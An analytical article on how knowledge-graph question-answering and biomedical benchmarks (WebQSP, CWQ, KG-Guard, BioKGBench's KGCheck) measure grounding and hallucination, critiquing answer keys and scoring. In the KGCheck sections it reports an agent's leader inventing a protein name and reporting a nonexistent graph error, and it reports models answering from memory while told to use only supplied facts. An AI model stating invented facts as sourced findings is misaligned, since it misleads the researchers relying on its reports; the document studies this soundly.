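The difference between hit rate and F1 is large on the two most widely used datasets. WebQSP has 1,639 test questions, drawn from what people type into Google. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) adds conditions to WebQSP's questions to make them harder. Both rely on Freebase, a public graph that closed in 2016. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to find relevant paths in the graph, which are then given to GPT-4o. In its best configuration on WebQSP, the system had a hit rate of 93.3% but an average F1 of 80.7 out of 100. On CWQ, the same configuration had a hit rate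 of 69.0% and an average F1 of 58.8.

### Does the answer come from the graph?

KGQA is attractive as a test of grounding because each answer can come with the triples that support it. Benzarin is a correct answer to the intersection question because the graph contains (Benzarin, treats, Marlow fever) and (Benzarin, acts on, protein K2). Anyone can look up these triples without having to interpret an abstract. But a high F1 is evidence of grounding only if the model took its answer from the graph, the answer key is right, and the graph isn't missing any relevant facts.

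F1 doesn't measure whether the entities came from the graph or the model's memory. GPT-4.1-mini scored 47.7 when Liu, Zhou and Wang gave it the WebQSP questions without a graph. Think-on-Graph, an agent that uses the same model but explores the graph, scored 57.5, and the model's memory alone could account for most of that score.

Canedo tested this more directly by varying the facts given to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 125 questions came from the LC-QuAD 2.0 and QALD-10 datasets. For each question, a program collected a subgraph of about 50 triples around the *answer path*, the triples that a correct query would follow to reach the answer. The models received this subgraph, the subgraph of an unrelated question, or no facts. Canedo used a strict prompt, with instructions to use only the supplied facts, and a permissive one, with instructions to combine the facts with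 the model's own knowledge. The F1 scores here run from 0 to 1 and compare the words of the answers.

| | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question's own subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Unrelated subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | not run |

With the permissive prompt, the models kept more than a third of their F1 when the triples were unrelated to the question. Those points came from memory, since F1 with unrelated triples was 0.551 on questions a model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions it couldn't. A KGQA system with a permissive prompt could therefore get a respectable score while retrieving nothing relevant.

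The results under the strict prompt better support using KGQA as a grounding test. Replacing the subgraph cut F1 almost to zero, so the 0.579 depended on the supplied facts. But this doesn't prove that the models followed the path. A model might have memorized the answer and reported it because the name appeared among the triples. Replacing the whole subgraph usually removes the name too, so this experiment can't rule that out. A tester would have to edit the path so that it led to a different answer, and Canedo didn't select the replacement triples to conflict with the correct answer.

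In another experiment, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced all the other triples with material from an unrelated question. The F1 of the four models tested barely changed, from 0.579 to 0.583. The path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so about half of what the models read was still relevant. The share of the models' cited triples that matched the supplied facts fell slightly, from 91.4% to 88.8%, a decline that F1 alone would not have shown.

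#### Where the nine-fold figure applies

When the models were given no facts, they scored 0.299 if they were free to answer from memory and 0.035 under the strict prompt, which told them to use only the provided facts. The first score is 8.63 times the second before rounding. A model that obeys the strict prompt has nothing to answer from when no facts are provided, so the gap shows that the models mostly obey it. The gap doesn't show that the prompt makes a working system nine times worse, because a working system supplies facts.

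Even in the empty condition, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the restriction. The 0.299 appears to come from a third prompt, which simply asked the models to answer to the best of their knowledge. The strict prompt also required a fixed format with a list of evidence.

Canedo couldn't determine how the strict prompt affects F1 when the right facts are present. The strict prompt produces answers in a fixed format, while the permissive prompt usually produces free prose, which the scoring program sometimes failed to read. The strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when the program had a backup method for reading prose, and to raise it by 0.039 when it didn't. Both differences were statistically significant, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show which result is right.

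The empty condition matters mainly because it can make a comparison misleading. Canedo first compared models given a subgraph and the strict prompt with models given neither. In that comparison, the graph seemed to lower F1 by 0.082 on three-step questions and by 0.338 on four-step ones. When both groups received the strict prompt, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 on three-step questions. The four-step estimate was also positive, but it rested on only 12 questions. Canedo retracted the original finding. Measuring what a graph adds requires giving models the same instructions with and without it.

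### Scoring where the answer came from

Liu, Zhou and Wang propose measuring the source of answers as well as their accuracy. Their *Knowledge Grounded Rate* weights each answer by how the system produced it, then averages the weights over all questions.

| Source of the final answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Queries to the graph alone | 1 |
| The graph supplies candidates or other partial results, and the model settles the answer with its own knowledge | 0.5 |
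| The model's memory alone | 0 |

In the question about American directors, an agent might find the directors in the graph and then decide from memory which of them are American. That answer would get a weight of 0.5. It could also be wrong, for instance if the agent labeled Tom Hooper, who is British, as American.

The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini, with both measures out of 100. Plan-on-Graph is an agent that plans and revises its route through the graph. Compositional Chain-of-Relations, the researchers' own system, also checks conditions such as nationality by querying the graph.

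| | WebQSP: F1 | WebQSP: grounded rate | CWQ: F1 | CWQ: grounded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 47.7 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

Both older agents have access to the whole graph but often answer from memory. Think-on-Graph's grounded rate of 30.3 on CWQ implies that between 39% and 70% of its answers came from memory alone, depending on how many got half weight. Much of the new system's advantage comes from checking conditions in the graph. Without that step, its grounded rate on CWQ fell from 69.1 to 49.8 and its F1 from 57.8 to 52.0.

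The researchers also multiply the grounded rate by F1 to get a combined score, which can be misleading. Suppose a system takes half of its answers from the graph and gets them all wrong, then takes the other half from memory and gets them all right. Its grounded rate and F1 are both 0.5, so its combined score is 0.25, although none of its correct answers is grounded. A system whose grounded answers are all right and whose remembered answers are all wrong would also score 0.25. Multiplying each answer's weight by its own F1 before averaging would give the first system a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.5.

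The rate also doesn't show whether a path through the graph fits the question. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the question is which movie starred the rapper Tupac and had a character named Woodson. One path runs from Tupac through his film roles to *Gridlock'd*, the right answer. Another reaches the same title through a music recording and its release. A system that answered from the second path would get full marks for accuracy and grounding, even though no fact on that path is about a film role.

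To check their own system, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer relied on the retrieved facts. The judge rated at least 90% of answers as doing so when GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini wrote them. This check covered only questions with at least one correct entity. It also tested only whether an answer agreed with the facts, so the model might have given the same answer without them.

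### Is the answer key right?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, manually checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 knowledge-graph question-answering datasets. They judged only 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP answers correct, and 49.33% of 300 from CWQ. Given the sample sizes, the true shares could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower for WebQSP and 6 for CWQ. Even so, the answer keys of WebQSP and CWQ, the field's two main tests, are unreliable. About 30 papers published between 2023 and 2025 used one or both to evaluate systems that combine graphs with language models.

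Some of the listed answers are wrong. WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others are out of date, such as Ollanta Humala for "Who is the president of Peru now?", as his term ended in 2016. Some lists of answers are incomplete. A question in another dataset asks for an American actress known for a film in which she also starred, but the only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan. The auditors also found questions that correcting the answers couldn't fix, such as "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" and "What does George Wilson do for a living?", where the name could refer to several people.

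Only some of these errors damage a test of grounding. If a graph from Humala's presidency lists him as president, a model that reads the graph should answer "Humala", and the outdated key will correctly mark that answer as grounded. The same key would mark a model wrong for naming his successor. A key that gives a year for a question about a place can't test either grounding or factuality. The paper's main text doesn't give the frequency of each type of error, so we can't tell how much of the 48% matters for grounding.

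The audit also changes what a high score means. If 52% is close to the true figure for WebQSP, then at least 41 of every 93 hits by Yao and colleagues' system were on questions whose answers the auditors would reject. Some of those hits may be correct answers that match one entry in an incomplete answer key. But the system must also be reproducing some of the dataset's mistakes, perhaps because it learned them from WebQSP's training questions or because the graph contains them too.

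Errors in the answer key may also affect Canedo's study, because 82 of its 125 questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0. The auditors judged only 38% of answers correct in a combined sample from the two versions of LC-QuAD. The comparisons between subgraphs are more reliable than the absolute scores, because every condition used the same questions and answer key.

A benchmark can have an accurate answer key and still be a poor test. FreeBaseQA had by far the most accurate answers in the audit, with 98.67% of those sampled correct, but GPT-4o answered 90.39% of its questions without a graph.

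#### A replacement dataset

Zhang and colleagues built a new dataset, KGQAGen-10k, in which every answer must match the result of a query. The program starts with an entity from Wikipedia's list of important topics and a sample of its neighbours in Wikidata. GPT-4.1 checks whether these facts can support a question that needs at least two steps. If they can't, the model picks entities to explore further, and the program adds more triples. Once there are enough triples, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answer, the triples that support it and a SPARQL query. The program runs the query, and if the result differs from the written answer, a smaller model tries up to three times to repair the query. The program drops questions that still fail.

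This procedure produced 15,451 questions, of which 10,787 were kept. The researchers checked 300 of them by hand and judged 289 (96.3%) correct. The query check confirms that the answer matches Wikidata, but it can't detect errors in Wikidata. It also can't guarantee that the question and the query mean the same thing, since one model wrote both.

The table shows accuracy on the 1,079 test questions. When an answer didn't exactly match the answer key, GPT-4o-mini checked whether it meant the same thing, so "Australian dollar" could match "AUD".

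| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, no graph | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o, no graph | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1, no graph | 57.0% |
| Plan-on-Graph with GPT-4o | 60.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, given the supporting triples | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the supporting triples | 84.9% |

Finding the right triples seems to be the main difficulty. When given those triples, LLaMA2-7B, a small and old model, beat every system that had to find them itself. But this condition is easy, because the supporting triples are the minimum needed for the answer and contain few other entities to choose from.

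The new dataset fixes most of the errors in the answer key, but a model can still answer many of the questions from memory. GPT-4o got more than half of them right without a graph, and exploring the graph with Plan-on-Graph added only 6 points. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well answer more from memory.

### A missing triple is not a false statement

In the F1 example, Estrine counted as a wrong answer because the graph doesn't list it as a treatment for Marlow fever. Suppose a trial has since found that Estrine does treat Marlow fever, but nobody has added the triple to the graph. All three drugs the model named are then correct, out of five correct answers in total, so its F1 should be 0.75 instead of 0.57.

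A triple shows that somebody entered a fact, but a missing triple may mean that the fact is false, that nobody has studied it, or that nobody has entered the result. A *closed-world* reading treats everything missing from the graph as false, while an *open-world* reading treats it as unknown. The closed-world reading is reasonable for a train timetable, where an unlisted train almost certainly doesn't run, but it suits medicine poorly because many relationships remain undiscovered. F1 still uses the closed-world reading, since it counts every entity outside the answer key as wrong.

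A gap in the graph can also make a false answer look correct. A query to the invented graph for drugs that act on K2 but do *not* treat Marlow fever returns Estrine, which is false if the trial is right. A query for the number of drugs that treat Marlow fever returns four instead of five. A model that copied either result would get full marks, and its answer would be traceable to the graph. Questions that involve "not", "only", "how many" or "the most" depend on the graph being complete in the relevant area.

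One solution is to ask for the answer *according to the graph*. Estrine is then an unsupported answer to the original question, whether or not it is true, and F1 measures agreement with the graph. This is legitimate to test, but a wrong answer should then count as a hallucination only in the sense that the source doesn't support it. Testing whether the answer is true requires checking the graph against outside evidence, as BioKGBench's agents do when they look for outdated entries.

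The subgraph that a model receives can lack facts that the full graph contains. Excluding questions that ask for a count, Canedo found that only 92 of 117 subgraphs contained every correct answer, and seven contained none. For those seven, a model had to say that the facts didn't contain the answer to obey the strict prompt, and it would have scored zero for doing so. A model that disobeyed the prompt and answered from memory could have scored full marks.

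### Flagging wrong entities with KG-Guard

A user can't tell from a score for a whole dataset which entity in a particular answer to distrust. The detector in *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) examines each returned entity separately. Its only inputs are the question, the subgraph and the entities that the language model returned, so it also works with models whose internal workings are not public.

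KG-Guard converts the names of entities and relations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It marks the entities that the question mentions and those that the model returned, then adds the question to the graph as a node connected to the entities it mentions. A small neural network passes information along the connections, so each entity's numbers also reflect the entities and relations around it. A final component combines these numbers with the question and estimates the probability that the entity is wrong.

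The detector is trained on past answers labelled using a dataset's answer key. Any returned entity that isn't in the key counts as "hallucinated". The tests used WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG (a Polish dataset based on Wikidata), with answers from Llama 4 Scout. F1 measures how well each method finds the entities labelled "hallucinated".

| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
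| Marking every entity as wrong | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Asking the answering model 10 more times | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with the model's stated reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |

KG-Guard has a large lead on WebQSP. On the other two datasets, CWQ and PUGG, about 72% of the returned entities were wrong, so a program that marks every entity as wrong gets an F1 score of 83.5 without looking at the graph. KG-Guard beats that score by 3.9 points on CWQ and by only 0.8 on PUGG. F1 understates the difference between KG-Guard and the program, because a detector that rejects everything is useless in practice. On a measure of how well a method ranks wrong entities above right ones, KG-Guard scored 94.2 on CWQ and 90.0 on PUGG, against about 72 for the program.

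The repeated-questioning method flags an entity that rarely reappears when the model answers the same question again. It did slightly better than KG-Guard on PUGG but far worse on WebQSP, and it needs ten extra answers for each question. On WebQSP, 85% of the entities GPT-5-mini flagged were wrong, but it flagged only 45% of all the wrong entities.

The flags can also help correct answers. Sawczyn and colleagues told the answering model which of its entities KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again, up to five times. Its F1 rose from 59.5 to 72.5 on WebQSP, from 57.2 to 71.7 on CWQ and from 53.1 to 67.2 on PUGG. Most of the gain came after the first attempt.

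KG-Guard needs labelled examples, and the researchers trained a separate detector for each combination of answering model and retrieval method. KG-Guard can't assess an abstention, because "unknown" isn't an entity in the graph. If the right answer is missing from the subgraph, the correction loop can't find it, since the model reads the same triples each time.

The labels are a more serious weakness. They come from the same answer keys that Zhang and colleagues audited, so on WebQSP and CWQ the detector learned partly from wrong, outdated and incomplete answers. For example, a correct answer naming Peru's current president would count as a hallucination. The corrected answers were scored against the same keys, so some of the 13-point gain on WebQSP may reflect closer agreement with the keys' mistakes. The labels also don't show where an answer came from. An entity that the model remembered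 without using the graph counts as correct if it appears in the key.

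## BioKGBench: agents that check a knowledge graph against databases and papers

An answer can match a knowledge graph and still be false, because the graph may be wrong. BioKGBench, by Lin and colleagues, includes a task called knowledge-graph checking, or *KGCheck*, in which an agent checks entries in a graph against outside databases and papers. Two simpler tasks test the skills it requires, which are querying a graph and judging claims against abstracts.

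### What the designers wanted to replace

In 2024, researchers mostly tested biomedical agents with exam-style questions. The MedAgents paper, for example, used nine question-answering datasets to test a system in which several agents collaborate on medical problems. Because models can answer such questions from knowledge stored in their parameters, Lin and colleagues designed BioKGBench to test whether an agent can use databases and papers. They also asked biomedical experts what agent they would most like for their daily research, and the experts often described one that reviews the literature and verifies claims.

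This is a good reason to build a different test, but the paper doesn't show that the new test reveals anything an exam would miss. To show that, Lin and colleagues would have had to give the same models both kinds of test and compare the results, and neither the paper nor its appendices include such a comparison.

Across the 13 models tested in BioKGBench, the rank correlation between scores on the graph questions and scores on the claims is 0.83, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the other. General ability may explain most of both scores, in which case an exam might have ranked the models in much the same order. However, the models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4, and such a wide range tends to produce a high correlation between almost any two tests.

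### Questions about 19 million relations

The graph is an extract from the Clinical Knowledge Graph, which combines facts from many biomedical databases. The extract has 484,955 entities of 12 kinds, including proteins, genes, diseases and tissues, and 18,959,943 relations between them. About 89% of the relations link a protein to a tissue, a disease or a part of the cell.

People wrote templates such as "Which pathway are the proteins <Protein1> and <Protein2> both annotated in?" and a program filled in the names from the graph to produce 698 questions. About 56% of the questions take one step, 29% take several, and 15% require the intersection of two or more sets. The model gets five tools, which list an entity's relations, show what kinds of neighbours it has, fetch those neighbours, and intersect or merge lists. It can use one tool per turn and has 15 turns.

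In the prompt's worked example, the question is which biological processes are associated with the protein that the gene GOLT1A encodes. The model looks up the gene's relations and follows the "translated into" relation to the protein Q6ZVE7. It then looks up the protein's relations and fetches the neighbours that are biological processes. Three of the four results describe transport within the cell. The fourth is "biological_process", which is only the name of the category, but the example answer includes it because it is in the graph.

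The table shows six of the 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. It also includes their results on the claims.

| | Graph questions: F1 | Graph questions: answered within 15 turns | Claims: right verdict | Claims: right evidence quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.8 | 88.4% | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.7 | 97.0% | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 74.7 | 96.1% | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| GLM-4 | 72.4 | 82.7% | 86.9% | 86.5% |
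| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.5 | 77.9% | 72.5% | 39.1% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 43.7 | 82.2% | 26.3% | 35.8% |

GPT-4 has the highest F1 even though it failed to answer more than a tenth of the questions in time. If those questions scored zero, it averaged about 92.5 on the rest, compared with 83 for Llama 3 70B, so most of the points it lost came from not finishing. Lin and colleagues suggest that commercial models may be more cautious about deciding that they have found the answer.

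Many of the questions identify proteins only by codes, so the task tests fairly well whether a model can read a graph, but it is a poor test of whether the answers are true because the answer key comes from the same graph. In the 16 datasets that Zhang and colleagues audited, only 57% of answers were factually correct on average. BioKGBench avoids transcription mistakes because a program copied its answers from the graph, but any error in the graph also becomes an error in the key, including the kind that agents have to find in KGCheck.

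### Claims, quotations and memory

The 1,385 claims come from SciFact and from PubMedQA, whose questions Lin and colleagues turned into statements. One resulting claim, "Therapeutic anticoagulation in the trauma patient is safe", is labeled "refute".

For each claim, a program searches 5,664 abstracts for the 50 passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model. The model must return a verdict and copy out the sentences that justify it. The prompt tells the model not to use its own knowledge.

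Always answering "support" would score 65%, and three of the 13 models did worse than that. The best, GLM-4, scored about 22 points above 65%, so the stronger models were doing more than repeating the most common label.

Only 1.7% of the claims, about 24, are labeled "not enough information" (NEI), and the prompt allows only "supports" or "refutes" as answers. The grading program has an "unsure" category, but a model can use it only by disobeying the prompt, so a model that finds no relevant passage has to guess. BioKGBench therefore loses one of the main advantages of claim verification, which is giving credit for a correct NEI.

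#### Right verdicts without the right evidence

Lin and colleagues also measured how often the quoted sentences matched the evidence in the original datasets. Qwen1.5 7B gave the right verdict on 72.5% of the claims but quoted the right evidence for only 39.1%. If both figures are shares of all the claims, the model gave the right verdict without the right evidence on at least a third of them.

Lin and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that models have biomedical knowledge stored in their weights. They may be right, but a small model could reach 72.5% with little knowledge by favouring "support", since always giving that answer gets 65%. Some of the model's quotations may also have been reasonable choices that the annotators hadn't marked.

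GPT-4, by contrast, quoted the right evidence more often than it gave the right verdict, so it must have misjudged some claims after quoting the right sentences. The two rates don't determine how often it got both right on the same claim, which is what SciFact's stricter score measures. That figure could be anywhere from 71.6% to 83.9%.

#### Why did irrelevant abstracts help?

In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues varied which abstracts the program could search. Accuracy rose when these included irrelevant abstracts, although the researchers had expected it to fall.

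| Abstracts searched | Qwen1.5 72B: right verdict | Qwen1.5 72B: right evidence | Llama 3 70B: right verdict | Llama 3 70B: right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with evidence on the claim | 84.3% | 88.2% | 82.1% | 89.9% |
| The 1,888 with evidence on any of the claims | 84.4% | 88.1% | 82.2% | 90.4% |
| All 5,664 | 86.2% | 82.1% | 86.0% | 86.9% |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the models used connections across the literature, a form of "analogical reasoning", but they don't give an example of a model doing this.

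Another possibility is that the models were answering from memory. A model that sees only the relevant abstract may misinterpret it, but one that sees passages mostly about other things may fall back on what it already knows. PubMedQA appeared in 2019 and SciFact in 2020, so the models' training text could have included the papers and even the labels. Answering from memory would explain why the verdicts improved while the quotations got worse. A model can do well on PubMedQA from memory, as the much newer GPT-5.4 showed when it answered without papers.

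The additional abstracts may also have been more relevant than they seemed. When Wadden and colleagues expanded SciFact's collection, they found evidence that nobody had labeled. If some of the additional abstracts in BioKGBench also bear on the claims, a model could use them to reach a better verdict but lose credit for quoting them.

The published results don't distinguish between these explanations. Testing the models without the abstracts would show how well they do from memory, and reversing the finding in an abstract would show whether they follow it. Lin and colleagues report neither experiment, so a score of 86% on the claims isn't good evidence that the models based their verdicts on the papers.

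### How an agent checks one entry

KGCheck has 225 items of four types. In all of them, "support" means the graph agrees with the outside source, and "refute" means it doesn't.

| What the agent checks | Items | When the answer is "refute" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an entry should exist | 45 | The graph still has an entry that the outside database has removed |
| An attribute of an entry, such as a protein's name | 55 | The attribute is wrong or missing |
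| A relation in the graph | 58 | Outside evidence contradicts it |
| A possible relation that isn't in the graph | 67 | Outside evidence confirms it, so the graph has a gap |

Lin and colleagues built a baseline system, BKGAgent, with three agents that run on the same language model. A leader plans the work and gives the final answer, a graph agent queries the graph, and a validation agent consults outside sources. These are UniProt (a protein database), STRING (a database of protein interactions), and 51 full papers selected by experts.

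One item asks the system to check the relation between the proteins P23588 and Q14152. In a successful run:

1. The leader makes a plan and asks the graph agent to look up the relation.
2. The graph agent queries the graph and finds that the two proteins, EIF4B and EIF3A, have the relation "curated interacts with".
3. The leader passes this on to the validation agent. The user's instructions say that "curated" relations require evidence from the literature.
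4. The validation agent searches the papers and reports that one of them supports the interaction in several places.
5. The leader compares the two reports and answers "support".

This resembles a curator's work more than answering exam questions does, but the user tells the system which entry to check, and the search covers 51 papers rather than the whole literature. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that agents would need to find suspicious entries themselves, and leave that to future work.

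### Why the right tools led to wrong answers

With GPT-4, BKGAgent's reported accuracy was 64.5% on items it had to check in web databases and 61.5% on items it had to check in papers. With Llama 3 70B, the figures were 38.1% and 41.5%. The appendix gives a more detailed breakdown, including how often the graph agent chose the right tool.

| Task | Items | GPT-4: right graph tool | GPT-4: right answer | Llama 3 70B: right graph tool | Llama 3 70B: right answer |
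|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated interaction between proteins, checked in papers | 32 | 78.1% | 71.9% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Other interaction between proteins, checked in STRING | 60 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 36.7% |
| Protein attribute, checked in UniProt | 55 | 32.7% | 60.0% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| Protein's existence, checked in UniProt | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 42.2% |
| Relation between a protein and something else, checked in papers | 33 | 57.6% | 51.5% | 100% | 21.2% |

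This breakdown matches three of the four headline figures but not GPT-4's 64.5%. GPT-4's rows for the web databases add up to 116 correct answers out of 160, or 72.5%. The breakdown is probably right, since no whole number of correct answers out of 160 gives 64.5%.

Llama 3 70B chose the right tools far more often than GPT-4 but gave many more wrong answers. On the 45 items about a protein's existence, both of its assistants chose the right tool every time, yet it answered only 19 correctly.

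One cause is the meaning of "support", which is the right answer when the graph and the database agree. The protein entry A2RUG3 is missing from both the graph and UniProt, so the right answer is "support", but an agent could easily answer "refute" because the entry doesn't exist. In one of the published failures, the graph agent found no relation between two proteins and the validation agent found one in STRING. Together these findings showed a gap in the graph, but the leader answered "support" because the relation was real.

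Lin and colleagues found other causes in the agents' messages. The Llama team often had the right answer but kept exchanging messages instead of sending it to the user. Llama 3 could also process only 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, too few for long papers. It returned a final answer on only 63.1% of the items that required long papers.

The validation agent could also misread the papers. When it checked whether the proteins CAND1 and CUL1 interact, it found papers saying that CUL1 interacts with TIP120A, which is another name for CAND1. It still rejected the relation because it saw no direct evidence of a "curated interacts with" relationship. Lin and colleagues say that it was looking for an exact match.

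#### Right answers from invented facts

GPT-4's results on protein attributes show the opposite pattern. Its graph agent chose the right tool on 18 of the 55 items, yet the team answered 33 correctly, so at least 15 of the correct answers came without the right tool.

In one published case, the leader made up a protein's name instead of asking the graph agent for it. The graph had no name for this protein, but UniProt did. The invented name didn't match UniProt's, so the leader answered "refute", which was correct because a missing name also counts as an error.

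The same behaviour led to a wrong answer in another case. The leader wrote that the graph's name for the protein A8K1B4 was "Interleukin-6", while UniProt gave "ADAM17". It then reported a nonexistent error in the graph. The leader hallucinated in both cases, in that it stated something false that no source supported, but only the second hallucination lowered the score.

The prompt may have caused some of GPT-4's trouble with tools. Lin and colleagues gave the agents one worked example for each kind of task because open models did badly without it, but GPT-4 had done better without the example in early tests. In one run, a graph agent looked up the two proteins from the example instead of those in the task, until the leader corrected it.

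The comparison with other systems is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, state-of-the-art agents failed or did poorly on the benchmark, but the paper gives KGCheck scores only for BKGAgent. It compares BKGAgent with nine other systems by listing their features, such as whether they can query a knowledge graph.

### How much can a program score without checking anything?

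The correct answer is "support" for 129 of the 225 items, so a program that always answered "support" would score 57%. According to the detailed breakdown, BKGAgent scored 69% with GPT-4 and 39% with Llama 3 70B. With GPT-4, it got 27 more items right than that program would, but some of its correct answers rest on invented facts.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' correct answers were often due to chance, because a random guess between two answers is right half the time. They also warn that the agent's verdicts are unreliable, since it can reach the right verdict through a wrong analysis. In one case, the agents had to check whether the graph should link a protein to a tissue. The graph had no such relation, and the validation agent found no evidence for one in the papers. Given those findings, the leader agent should have answered "support", because nothing contradicted the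 graph. Instead, it misread the instructions and answered "refute". That was the correct answer, because the relation does exist and the validation agent had missed it.

The items about relations may have a more serious problem. The graph contains 58 of the 125 relations and lacks the other 67, and the answers are likewise 58 "support" and 67 "refute". These totals can match only if the number of wrongly recorded relations equals the number of correctly omitted ones. The simplest explanation is that both numbers are zero, so every recorded relation is correct and every missing one should be in the graph. Six of the worked cases in the appendix fit this pattern.

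If the pattern holds throughout, an agent doesn't need outside evidence for any of these items. It can look up the relation in the graph and answer "support" if it is there and "refute" if it isn't. A program that did this, and always answered "support" on the other 100 items, would get

$$\frac{125 + 71}{225} \approx 87\%.$$

This is far above BKGAgent's score, even though the program would never open UniProt, STRING or a paper. The inference rests on totals and a few cases, so it isn't certain. But it suggests that the benchmark could easily be improved by including recorded relations that papers contradict and missing relations for which a thorough search finds no evidence. Scoring the evidence along with the verdict would also help, and Lin and colleagues propose something similar.

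### Outdated entries and hallucinations

Lin and colleagues report 96 errors in the graph, which are the items with the answer "refute". Human annotators found these errors, and they were already in the answer key when BKGAgent was tested. To find errors in individual entries, the annotators checked the databases' records of removed and updated entries and then queried the graph. For many of the relations, experts read the relevant papers. Lin and colleagues say that BKGAgent identified some of the errors, but they don't say how many.

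The 96 errors also don't mean that 43% of the graph is wrong. The annotators looked for entries that had changed, so the items aren't a random sample of the graph's 19 million relations.

Lin and colleagues describe KGCheck as a way to detect "knowledge hallucination" in large bodies of data, but an outdated database entry is a different kind of error from a model's hallucination. If UniProt removes a protein entry and the graph keeps it, a model that reports the entry from the graph is relying on an identified but outdated source. When BKGAgent's leader invented the name "Interleukin-6", it had no source. KGCheck scores whether an agent detects errors in the graph, so the agent's own hallucinations affect the score only when they change its final answer.

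Many of the 96 errors may not be outdated facts either. Lin and colleagues blame the errors on graphs not being updated after they are built, but they built this one from April 2024 data and checked it against May 2024 databases. If the pattern in the answers holds, 67 of the errors are missing relations, and it seems unlikely that so many were added to the databases within a month. Some may have been missing from the graph from the start, for example because the import left them out.

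The outside check is also not fully independent, because UniProt and STRING were among the databases used to build the graph. If the graph and UniProt give the same name for a protein, this shows only that the graph copied UniProt correctly, not that UniProt is right. The items that require papers come closer to testing whether an entry is true, but there are only 65 of them.

### What has happened since 2024

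No BioKGBench results appear to have been published for models from 2025 or 2026. The research group behind the benchmark describes its work in AutoLab Westlake's *Knowledge-Driven Agentic System for Science*, which still lists only the 2024 preprint for BioKGBench. It also lists THE-Tree, a 2025 project that helps verify scientific ideas by tracing how they developed.

We can therefore learn little about current agents from the existing scores. A newer model with a longer context window wouldn't run into Llama 3's 8,000-token limit, and it might be less likely to misread "support". But better models wouldn't fix the problems with the test items. An agent could still score high on KGCheck by looking only at the graph, and on the claims by answering from memory.

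Biomedical benchmarks have moved towards longer research tasks. *LABBench2* (2026) lists BioKGBench among the tests of applied scientific work and repeats the complaint that many benchmarks test rote knowledge. *BixBench3* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out entire computational studies from raw data. Neither is a new version of KGCheck.

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) is closer to BioKGBench's graph questions. It tests ways of automatically checking agents that query a knowledge graph of UniProt's data. Seven models each answered 210 questions three times, giving 4,410 answers. Only 3,383 of these contained a query that could be checked, so a checker that examines queries could not assess the other 23%.

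AutoLab Westlake's dataset page, *BioKGBench-Dataset*, describes KGCheck in the opposite direction from the paper. According to the page, the agent receives a claim and checks whether the graph supports it, but in the paper the agent checks the graph against outside sources. The biomedical agent *KGARevion* works in the direction the page describes. It has a language model write triples from memory, then checks them against a knowledge graph and filters out the errors.

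## Using papers and knowledge graphs to check what a model writes

SciFact and KGCheck measure how well a system judges statements it is given, not how often it makes unsupported statements of its own. For example, BKGAgent's leader could invent a protein's name during KGCheck and still get full marks for a correct verdict.

Verification can be a task for the model or a way to check what the model writes. In the task, the model receives a claim and the grader scores its verdict. To measure the model's own hallucinations directly, a checker must instead look for evidence for each statement in text the model wrote.

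A model that can usually recognise an unsupported sentence may still write many of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search the web and write reports with citations. It used GPT-5 mini to look for errors, and the model's labels matched people's on 38 of 50 sentences. GPT-5 mini also wrote the chapters in one of these systems, where about 48% of its sampled sentences went beyond the material it had been given. The 48% is uncertain because GPT-5 mini was grading its own sentences, and the 50 sentences that people checked came from a different system.

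### From a page of text to a share of supported claims

A checker splits the text into single claims, searches documents or a knowledge graph for evidence for each one, labels each claim, and reports the share that the evidence supports. HalluLens did this for long replies, using Wikipedia as the source of evidence.

González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025), in *TripleCheck*, give an example of splitting. A sentence says that vitamin B12 deficiency raises homocysteine, which is a risk factor for heart disease. It becomes two triples:

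(vitamin B12 deficiency, increases, homocysteine levels)

(homocysteine, is a risk factor for, heart disease)

The checker can now accept one and reject the other.

Splitting can also change what a sentence means. In another of their examples, the "leukemia associated" form of a protein called Rho guanine nucleotide exchange factor represses the protein RhoA in response to SRC activation. The first triple drops "leukemia associated", which turns a statement about one protein into one about a whole family. The second adds a claim that isn't in the sentence, that SRC activation *induces* the factor. If the checker then finds no evidence for either triple, the writer will be penalized for claims the writer never made.

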